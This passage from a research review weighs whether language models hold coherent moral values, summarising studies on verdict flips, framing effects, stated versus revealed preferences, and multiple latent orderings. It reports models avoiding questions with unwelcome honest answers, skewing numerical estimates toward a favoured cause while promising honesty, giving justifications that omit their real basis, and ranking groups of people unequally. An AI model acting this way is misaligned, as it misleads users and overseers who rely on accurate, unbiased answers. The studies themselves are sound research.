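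The paper's abstract reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between this variation and the flip rate, but its main text reports 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.49 for DeepSeek. The lower figures come from a safer method, which measures variation on fourteen of the runs and counts flips against the remaining one, so that a single odd answer can't raise both measures.

A correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation in flip rates, and one of 0.23 for about 5%. GPT-4.1's correlation is probably low partly because its answers hardly varied, which left little uncertainty to correlate with flip rates. The researchers' statistical model predicted flips in 15% to 25% of cases when entropy was 0.05, and in 35% to 55% when it was 0.40. Uncertainty clearly matters, but it can't explain why models changed verdicts they had given almost every time.

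If a small change to a close case reverses a judgment, the reversal fits both coherent values and fragmented intuitions. Someone with one coherent outlook will find some cases so nearly balanced that a small change can tip them, and someone with many separate reactions will find cases where two of them conflict. Reversals in cases that had seemed settled are harder to reconcile with coherence, provided the change was irrelevant.

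### How steady people are

When a person changes her mind about a hard case, we usually still think she has values. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how often people change their minds about such cases. They gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could cause one death to save five people, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed.

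The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. On the average dilemma, 49% of participants changed their rating, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not". The share who crossed ranged from 8% for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% for one about gas.

Most of these changes don't seem to have come from reflection. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, those who had already changed a rating were more likely to change it again, as if they had no settled view. Participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about a scenario or discussing it accounted for only about 17% of the changes between the first two rounds. The level of stability may not be specific to dilemmas about killing, since Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found similar stability for two questionnaires about morality in general.

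The four models were at least this steady. DeepSeek V3 varied the most, and its figures imply that two of its verdicts on the same story would differ about 9% of the time, assuming they varied between only two options. The comparison is rough because quarrels may be easier to judge than killings, and because a week of experience separated the people's answers but not the models'.

People also respond to changes that almost no one would defend as relevant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In a later study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tried to eliminate this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

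Some participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, one where a person diverts a runaway boxcar with a switch and one where a person pushes a man into its path. Of those who judged the switch first, 24% rated the two acts equally, compared with 45% of those who judged the push first. Participants who had just condemned the push tended to judge the switch more harshly, which suggests that trying to be consistent can make judgments depend on context.

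Half the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effect of order. Expertise didn't reduce it either. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equal ratings ranged from 26% to 56% depending on the order of the cases. These figures include a variant of the push in which the man falls through a trapdoor.

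Schwitzgebel and Cushman also described disasters in two ways. In one scenario, a disease threatens 800 people, and the choice is between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. When the options mentioned deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options mentioned people saved. Different philosophers saw each wording, but if the two groups were alike, at least 47% would have answered differently under the other wording. The true share could be higher, because some people might switch in the opposite direction, which would shrink the gap between the groups. For similar reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers should show both wordings to the same people.

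In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that the way a question is asked can reverse people's moral rankings in sacrificial dilemmas. A flip rate of 24.3%, or an effect from how a prompt is arranged, would therefore not show that a model's values are more fragmented than a philosopher's, though both might be fragmented.

### Facts that might justify a different verdict

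Some changes to a scenario should affect the moral judgment. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) collects 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. A consequentialist variation spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing a greater loss of life. An emotional variation described the suffering, for instance with terrified screams. A relational variation replaced strangers with people close to the agent, so that the hostages became "your family". The researchers put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three forms of the question and both orders of the options. They measured the effect of a variation as

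shift = P(breaks the rule, varied story) − P(breaks the rule, original story).

Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variations had the largest effect on average, followed by the emotional and then the relational ones.

Whether the relational shift is reasonable depends on one's view of family ties. The other two shifts are harder to judge, because Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to leave the core outcomes alone and change only how prominent they were. If GPT-4o did so, a model that had already weighed those outcomes had no new reason to change its answer. But if "greater loss of life" suggested that more people would die, a sensible judge should have changed their answer too.

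Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant changes for comparison. Extra text of any kind might have pulled the models' answers towards 50%, which would have looked like a shift towards breaking the rule because most models started well below 50%. If that were the cause, the models that favoured the rule most firmly should have moved furthest, but they moved about as much as the others, which makes this explanation less likely.

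The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the scenarios. Their judgments shifted by 12.2 percentage points for the relational variations, 10.5 for the emotional ones and 8.3 for the consequentialist ones. People were about as sensitive as the models, but mostly to different changes.

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't always change their judgments in the same scenarios as people did. GPT-4o mini matched people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely for the consequentialist and emotional variations. The evidence for this is weak. If participants were spread evenly, about 33 people judged each version of a scenario, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points, which is larger than the average shift.

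Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control this sensitivity directly in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of variation, they averaged the difference in the network's internal activity between original and varied stories over about 100 scenarios. Adding this average to the network's activity while it judged 32 new scenarios made the shifts larger. Subtracting it removed the shifts, and subtracting more made the model stricter about the rule than it had been on the original stories.

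An adjustment that works on new scenarios is modest evidence that the model's sensitivity has some structure shared across stories. But the adjustment might simply push the model towards or away from breaking rules. Such a crude adjustment would also work on new scenarios, and it would explain why subtracting too much overshot.

The persuasive cues in the Reddit experiment are also hard to classify. When a narrator admits, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," he supplies new evidence. Insisting that he did nothing wrong shows his attitude but doesn't change what he did, and it increased the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points.

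In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models initially judged that nobody was at fault. When the story's closing question about his conduct was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. If the models were judging only whether he should have questioned her, his later confidence shouldn't have mattered, though a person might also take the remark as a sign of arrogance and read the rest of the story less charitably.

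### Contradictions in formal logic

A model can also give compatible verdicts for incompatible reasons. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) checks what models wrote about four scenarios for contradictions. In one, a mother dying with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store.

For each scenario, the researchers wrote nine prompts, three for each of three ethical schools. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by their effects on well-being, and virtue ethics by the character they express. Each prompt contained a claim in the style of its school, without naming the school, followed by the question "Is this morally correct?"

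The researchers and a set of Gemini-based programs translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. Two answers contradict each other if one implies that an act is obligatory and the other implies that not doing it is permitted. The researchers compared every pair of each model's three answers and reported contradictions in up to 78% of pairs.

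That figure comes from the dementia scenario with the deontological prompts, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios, schools and models, the published results show 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or 18%. Each set has three answers, so one answer that differs from the other two creates two conflicts. The models answered each prompt only once, so some conflicts could be due to chance. All three models were also small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

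A more serious problem is that the prompts for one school sometimes concerned opposite acts. One deontological prompt included the claim that lying to the mother violated a universal duty to be truthful. Another included the claim that telling her the truth put a rigid rule ahead of the duty to protect her. The question in both was whether the claim was correct, so someone who consistently favoured the lie would have to answer no to the first and yes to the second. The prompts also stressed different duties, and many deontologists accept that duties can conflict.

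Some of the answers reported as contradictory are compatible. Llama 3.1 8B wrote in one answer that whether the lie was right depended on its motives and consequences, and in another that the decision depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted these as a conflict because one answer's translation described a state of affairs and the other's described an obligation.

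In another example, the model called funding small library branches "morally justifiable", and the translation turned this into an obligation. That obligation then conflicted with a remark elsewhere that funding busy branches might also be justifiable. Two policies can both be justifiable, so the translation created the conflict. With this many problems in the method, even the overall rate of 18% is poor evidence of fragmentation.

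### Patterns across many vignettes

Changing the details of a story tests how much a model's judgment depends on them. Comparing a model's judgments of many unrelated stories can show whether those judgments share any broad tendencies. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate from 0 to 4 how wrong the behaviour was in each of 116 one-sentence vignettes. In one, a girl ignores her father's orders by taking the car after her curfew.

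The vignettes are based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A few vignettes describe someone breaking only a social convention. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Models from the same company tended to have similar profiles. For most companies, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

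Each score averages over many different stories, so a reaction to one word is unlikely to explain these profiles. But a model's average can be steady even if its judgments vary from story to story. For example, a model that objects to disobedience only when a father gives the orders could have the same authority score as one that respects authority in general. Kirgis also found that models with high loyalty scores tended to have high authority and sanctity scores. This correlation is across models, so the three concerns could still be unconnected within any one model.

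Since Kirgis didn't reword the vignettes or vary single facts, the ratings can't show why a model has the profile it does. Contrasting scenarios could easily test one of his suggestions, that models may rate disloyalty leniently because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward in training. If he's right, the leniency should disappear in stories where someone could have been loyal without deceiving anyone.

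## Whether stated values match choices and conduct

Most of the experiments described so far asked models what they thought of outcomes or stories. Anyone who relies on a model also needs to know whether it acts on these opinions. Researchers usually study this by comparing what a model says it values (stated preferences) with what its choices or actions show (revealed preferences). These two labels cover four different things, which studies often fail to distinguish.

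Suppose a company uses a model to process staff expenses. When asked whether honesty matters more than loyalty to colleagues, the model answers yes, which endorses a principle. When asked about an imaginary clerk who finds a friend's forged taxi receipt, it answers that she should report it, which is a verdict on a hypothetical case. Later the model finds a forged receipt among the real claims and has to make and carry out a choice, either flagging it or approving the payment. Its effort, meaning how carefully it checks the other 400 receipts, might also depend on whose they are.

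A model's stated values can differ from its choices and conduct without being incoherent. A mismatch counts against coherence only if the model's values gave us a reason to expect a match. The principle that honesty matters more than loyalty doesn't settle what to do when the lie is trivial and the betrayal serious. A model may think a clerk should report her friend, but have instructions to leave such matters to a manager. An auditor may like one department better than another and still check both with equal care, because she thinks the job requires it.

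### Principles and hypothetical cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared principles with verdicts. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and several concrete cases to go with each. They asked every general question in ten paraphrases to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, and then measured how often its answers to the cases followed that principle. The difference is the deviation:

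D = |P(principle, in the cases) − P(principle, in general)|.

A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63% of cases would score 0.37. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.355.

Some of these cases may not be deviations. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and that a driverless car should swerve into one person to spare five. When swerving would kill two people, it answered that the car should stay on course. Gu and colleagues count this as a switch from a utilitarian principle to a rule against targeting people. But the model had only endorsed sacrificing one life to save five. Someone who thinks such a sacrifice needs a very large benefit could give all three answers.

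Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. This is a question of fact, so the answer doesn't commit the model to any principle. GPT-4.1 said yes. Playing a man called Peter, it then chose the more attractive of two women. When only the names and sexes were changed, so that it played a woman called Kate, it chose the richer of two men. A model that believed men and women differ on average could answer this way consistently, if stereotypically. Its explanation is more troubling, because when asked to justify Kate's choice, it talked about compatibility and financial security and never mentioned her sex.

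The clearest double standard concerned an employee who contributes 5% less than others but insists on equal bonuses. The prompt offered two possible motives and no evidence for either. GPT-4.1 chose the desire to maximise pay when the employee was a colleague, but the difficulty of measuring performance when the employee was "you". The answers don't conflict with the principle they were meant to test, that pay should follow contribution, but they suggest that the word "you" triggers a more charitable reading.

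A fairer test needs a principle precise enough to imply an answer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test using medical decisions. Four models read patient records and either diagnosed an illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision. In separate prompts, they estimated the probability of illness and stated how bad they considered each kind of mistake.

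Suppose a model assigns a penalty of 4 to missing an illness, 1 to a false alarm and 0.3 to deferring. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 4p for ruling it out and 1 − p for diagnosing it. The model should therefore rule out illness when p is below 7.5%, defer between 7.5% and 70%, and diagnose above 70%. Yamin and colleagues checked how many of each model's decisions followed from its stated penalties. They also inferred the penalties that best fitted those decisions.

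| Model | Match with costs reported in general | Match with costs reported for specific cases | Match with costs inferred from decisions | Match with inferred costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
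| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's reported costs predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would be right a third of the time. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, so a rule of always deferring would score well there without revealing much about a model's values. For Llama, the inferred costs' lead over the case-specific reports nearly disappeared.

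In the last column, models were told their own probability estimates. This gave them no new information, yet the inferred costs changed substantially and the models deferred less. One explanation is that seeing the number triggers a different, more decisive way of handling the case. Another is that the models never worked out a probability when asked only for a decision. In that case, their values were the same throughout, but they applied them to a vaguer belief when they weren't given the estimate.

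Models also had trouble adopting costs that the researchers gave them. Their decisions usually moved in the right direction, but sometimes too little or too far, and some moved the wrong way. With high reasoning, GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.

### When a model may decline to choose

Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. If they had forced it to choose, they could have measured a gap between its verdicts and the principle it chose, but it might not have held that principle.

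Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this problem in 24 models, using 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and justice. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values had priority. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. Each method ranks the values from 1 to 16, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the rankings agree:

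ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks and n is 16. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0 and opposite rankings give −1.

When models had to choose every time, agreement between the value rankings from the abstract questions and the dilemmas varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2. The researchers then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and ignored those answers when ranking the values. Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7, and the typical distance between a value's two ranks fell from nearly six places to between three and four. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them dropped to around zero or below.

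The rise makes sense if forced answers to abstract questions are often arbitrary. A model with no preference between creativity and privacy still has to pick one, which adds noise to its ranking. Removing such answers leaves the preferences it states more readily, and these agree better with its verdicts. This is modest evidence for coherence, but only among the remaining preferences. Neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of responses to abstract questions, depending on the model.

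The fall is much weaker evidence. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and a model that is neutral on 90% of them makes only 12 decisive comparisons, too few to link all the values in one ranking, which takes at least 15. The dilemmas can have a similar shortage, because some models gave neutral answers almost every time, and "depends" may be the right answer to a hard dilemma. With so few decisive answers, a correlation near zero may mean that the rankings contain little information.

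Even a perfectly coherent model need not score 1. It could rank truthfulness above privacy in general and still protect a patient's medical history when the alternative is correcting a harmless fib. This may also explain why Mahajan and colleagues had little success in closing the gap by giving each model its own ranking of the values as an instruction before it answered the dilemmas. Agreement improved for a few models and fell for many, including all those in the Claude family. A ranking of 16 values doesn't show how much of one is worth giving up for another. Still, a model that derived its verdicts from its ranking shouldn't have followed the ranking less closely after being reminded of it.

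### Short answers and long ones

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared models' short decisions with their longer arguments about the same everyday dilemmas, because people seldom ask a chatbot for a single-letter answer. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it is associated with values such as honesty and courage, and staying silent with privacy and independence. Nair and Wang inferred each model's priorities among 301 values from its decisions in 1,360 dilemmas, then asked it for 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma, starting with those based on its most important values.

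In five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the priorities inferred from decisions correlated only weakly with those inferred from arguments. Post-training modestly improved the agreement. Priorities inferred from ten and twenty arguments were more similar to each other than either was to those inferred from five.

The scoring could explain part of this. Nair and Wang scored each value by how early it first appeared, averaged over the responses that mentioned it. Suppose a model puts privacy first in one dilemma and eleventh in another. If each response lists twenty arguments, both positions count and privacy gets a middling score. If each lists only five, the second response leaves privacy out, so only the first counts and privacy looks like a top priority. The score can therefore change even if the model orders its arguments the same way at both lengths.

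The long answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same request at a temperature of 0.9, especially for OLMo, one of the models whose long and short answers agreed least. This variation limits how closely the long answers can match the short ones. The mismatch is therefore a good reason to distrust one-word tests as a guide to how small models argue, but weaker evidence that their values are fragmented.

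### Choices the model has to carry out

None of these dilemmas required a model to do anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gu's "revealed" preferences were therefore answers to hypothetical questions, since a model told that it controls a trolley has little reason to believe it. In the 2026 study, 20 models had to choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose.

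In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. The job was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, they chose which of two questions to answer, most of them from the website Quora. In the third, they chose between pieces of professional work from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens to save money, but hadn't told the models this when they chose.

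When dull and creative tasks required the same amount of output, many models chose the shorter version more often for the dull tasks. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. It appeared across several kinds of task, so a single word in the prompt is unlikely to explain it.

More capable models also made fewer cycles. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, which is enough to create cycles. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions and only −0.25 for professional work, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all models, because choices that form cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable for judging whether a user can rely on the choices.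 But if the weak models' cycles come mainly from favouring a position, the trend is little evidence of how their values are organised.

In one experiment, researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a program compose questions that would call for similar writing. Nearly every model preferred answering these questions to answering any category of real questions from the public. This suggests that the same tastes guide both free writing and forced choices. However, the program's questions may also have been better written than the public's, and the models liked well-written questions.

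Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Given such a question and an otherwise similar one, a model would choose the other about 86% of the time, a difference of 310 Elo points. The model answers the question it chooses without lying, so this isn't dishonest in the usual sense. It would matter more if a model decided for itself which problems to raise with a client.

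We don't know whether doing a task has any downside for a model, so the comparison with paying people in experiments is loose. But the model's choice does determine which work it does, and a user would notice that.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to a model's answers to predict outcomes in the last round of a game, when the model has no later moves to plan for. It reports that the predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied with the game and the model.

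In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a much closer match between preferences and advice. They had five models choose between pairs of donation recipients drawn from a set of 72. In separate prompts, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the amounts had correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 with the models' preferences.

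These figures are high partly because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I support?" are similar questions. The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models to act on their preferences. Some models often declined to give donation advice, so the researchers repeated each request up to 100 times and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when they ranked the recipients lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. A third factor, such as how controversial an organisation is, could still explain both the low rank and the refusals.

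### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A model's preferences could also affect how well it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this with the same seven models whose utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Some of these preferences were disturbing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

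The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, the researchers compared an entry written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the outcomes.

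| What differed between the prompts | Entry whose win rate is shown | Win rate, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred or a less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause or no sponsored outcome | Harmful cause | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so preferred outcomes had at most a small effect. Larger differences in utility didn't increase the effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing an essay. The appeal to effort improved the work, so the models weren't already doing their best. A preferred outcome brought no such improvement against the same baseline prompt (48.6%).

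Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate models as desires motivate people, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first claim for the kind of incentive it used. The second claim needs more evidence, because a preference could do harm without affecting effort. A model that ranked nationalities as these did might write equally good grant proposals for everyone and still advise a charity to help some people before others. Slama's results on donation advice suggest that this is a realistic concern.

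The prize and its sponsor were also fictional, so a model may have treated the prize as irrelevant. But the harmful causes were fictional too, and they still made the work worse, so disbelief can't be the whole explanation. A harmful cause could trigger a refusal habit even if the model doesn't believe the cause is real, and some half-hearted answers may have remained after the researchers removed outright refusals.

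A better reason not to infer that the preferences are empty is that a well-trained assistant might rightly work equally hard whatever the reward. A surgeon who cares more about one patient than another should still operate equally well on both. In three of the four subjects, the outcomes were about saving people or animals, so both prompts usually offered something good, and equal effort could be a sign of fairness.

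The effect of the appeal to effort may be consistent with this reading. A model committed to doing its best shouldn't need to be told to, but an assistant may have a normal standard of work that it exceeds on request. The appeal made essays about 17 words longer and failure reports about 66 words longer, along with other changes that the judges liked. On this view, the model has a few commitments that apply to every task, as the coherence account requires: it follows instructions about effort, ignores rewards and holds back on harmful work.

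The fragmentation account explains the same figures just as easily. On this account, asking which outcome is better triggers a ranking, asking for an essay triggers essay-writing, and the two responses are unconnected. To test between these explanations, a researcher could tell a model that it has time to finish only one of two sponsored essays. Its preferences should affect which essay it finishes if fairness had been suppressing them, but they might not if the ranking was only a reaction to questionnaires.

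Slama and colleagues tested whether models' preferences affected their accuracy rather than their style. They told models that correct answers to yes-or-no reading questions would help a user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they liked, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The effects were below one percentage point. In the model with the strongest link between preference and accuracy, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

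The study found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but with only ten recipients and five attempts per task, it could have missed a small one. It suggests that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a user needs help. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations, strong enough to produce a steady ranking but too weak to affect the model's work. If the first explanation is right, models with less helpfulness training should show larger effects, but the study didn't test this.

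### When preferences do affect the work

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told three models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The models made more attempts for recipients they said they liked. The correlation between stated liking and number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about fifteen recipients, the lowest correlation could be due to chance.

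This is consistent with the essay result, because sending money benefits the recipient directly, while a better essay only improves the odds of winning a prize. An assistant also has no obvious standard for how long to persist, so its preferences may have more room to show.

Another of their experiments shows that a donation needn't be real to affect an answer. The researchers asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend. If the estimate came out above a threshold, they would give to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. Other prompts reversed the rule. Every prompt asked for the most accurate estimate, so the bet should have made no difference. If p is the share of estimates on the side that helps the good cause, the bias is

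bias = 2(p − 0.5).

The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that around 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58%. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these figures, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and because a low bias may only mean that a model cares less about the cause.

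In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots, then lowered its estimate to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. In its summarised chain of thought, it repeatedly promised an honest estimate that ignored the bet. Its stated principle and its conduct conflict within the same answer. The model may have been trying to be accurate but unable to detect its own bias, in which case the promise would be sincere but still useless to the user.

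The bias appeared across nine questions, including one about left turns on the road from Lisbon to Singapore, so the preference for good outcomes applies widely. That fits the coherence account. But the preference seems poorly connected to the model's commitment to accuracy, which should have kept it out of the estimates. The bias also wasn't proportionate to the stakes, since it was at or near its highest when the estimate decided only whether the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

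## Whether one model holds several coherent sets of values

A model that promises an honest estimate and then skews it to favour a good cause may have fragmented values. Or it may have several sets of values, each internally consistent, with the promise coming from one set and the estimate from another. Egan's atlas, from which a person uses different maps at different times, is a version of this idea. If a model does have several sets, testers who average its answers could find contradictions that no single set contains.

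### How consistent rankings produce a cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this problem for elections in 1785. Voters who each rank the candidates consistently can, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The clinic, school and well from the earlier charity example show how. Suppose a model judges charities by only one consideration at a time, and uses each of three considerations equally often:

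| Consideration in use | Resulting ranking | Clinic or school? | School or well? | Well or clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People helped | Clinic, school, well | Clinic | School | Clinic |
| Severity of need | Well, clinic, school | Clinic | Well | Well |
| Certainty of success | School, well, clinic | School | School | Well |
| Majority | None | Clinic, 2 to 1 | School, 2 to 1 | Well, 2 to 1 |

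Every ranking is consistent, but the majority choices form a cycle. In the earlier version of the example, the model weighed all three considerations at once, so it chose the clinic over the school every time. A model that uses one consideration per request would choose the clinic two times in three. A tester who recorded only the majority choice for each pair couldn't tell these models apart.

The test result also depends on how long the model keeps to one ranking. If it keeps the same ranking for a whole conversation, a tester who asks all three questions in that conversation will never see a cycle. If it picks one of its three rankings at random for each question, its answers will form a cycle a third of the time (8/27 + 1/27). Answers chosen by coin flip form a cycle only a quarter of the time, so a model with three consistent rankings can look less transitive than a model with no preferences.

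### Looking for several orderings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for this pattern in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. In a fourth task, they were given dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about driverless cars, and chose which of two people the car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels.

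They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter form of transitivity for choices that vary. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of requests in which a model chooses i over j. If pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ are both at least one half, then

pᵢₖ ≥ max(pᵢⱼ, pⱼₖ).

Suppose a model sacrifices an executive rather than a doctor 70% of the time, and the doctor rather than a child 80% of the time. If the model values all three on a single scale, and noise affects each equally, it should sacrifice the executive rather than the child at least 80% of the time. This is because the gap between the executive and the child is the sum of the two smaller gaps, and a larger gap makes the choice more reliable.

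Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of this standard on average. Some shortfall will occur by chance, so they simulated choices from a single noisy ordering for comparison. The simulation assumed only that a bigger gap between two items' average win rates never makes the leading item less likely to win. In every combination of wording and order, the real shortfall was reliably larger than the simulated one. On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which hardly matters in practice.

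The researchers conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices, and they apply this conclusion to the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. However, that model gives each option its own variance, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, three options with means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 all lie on one scale, yet the top option beats the bottom one 74% of the time, while the middle option beats it 84% of the time.

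A majority cycle is better evidence, because Mazeika's model can't produce one. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Their average shortfall includes both such cycles and milder failures, so it doesn't show how much of the excess would remain if each person in the dilemmas had a separate variance.

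To look for several orderings, the researchers fitted a mixture model:

pᵢⱼ = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))) ].

In this formula, the language model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ, it then picks one of the two items at random, which allows for hard choices. Otherwise, it chooses according to the scores θ that ordering k gives them. The fit could use up to five orderings, and the researchers summarised the result as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). This number is 2 for two equally common orderings and about 1.4 for two orderings used 90% and 10% of the time.

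| Source of the choices | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
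| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices between held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

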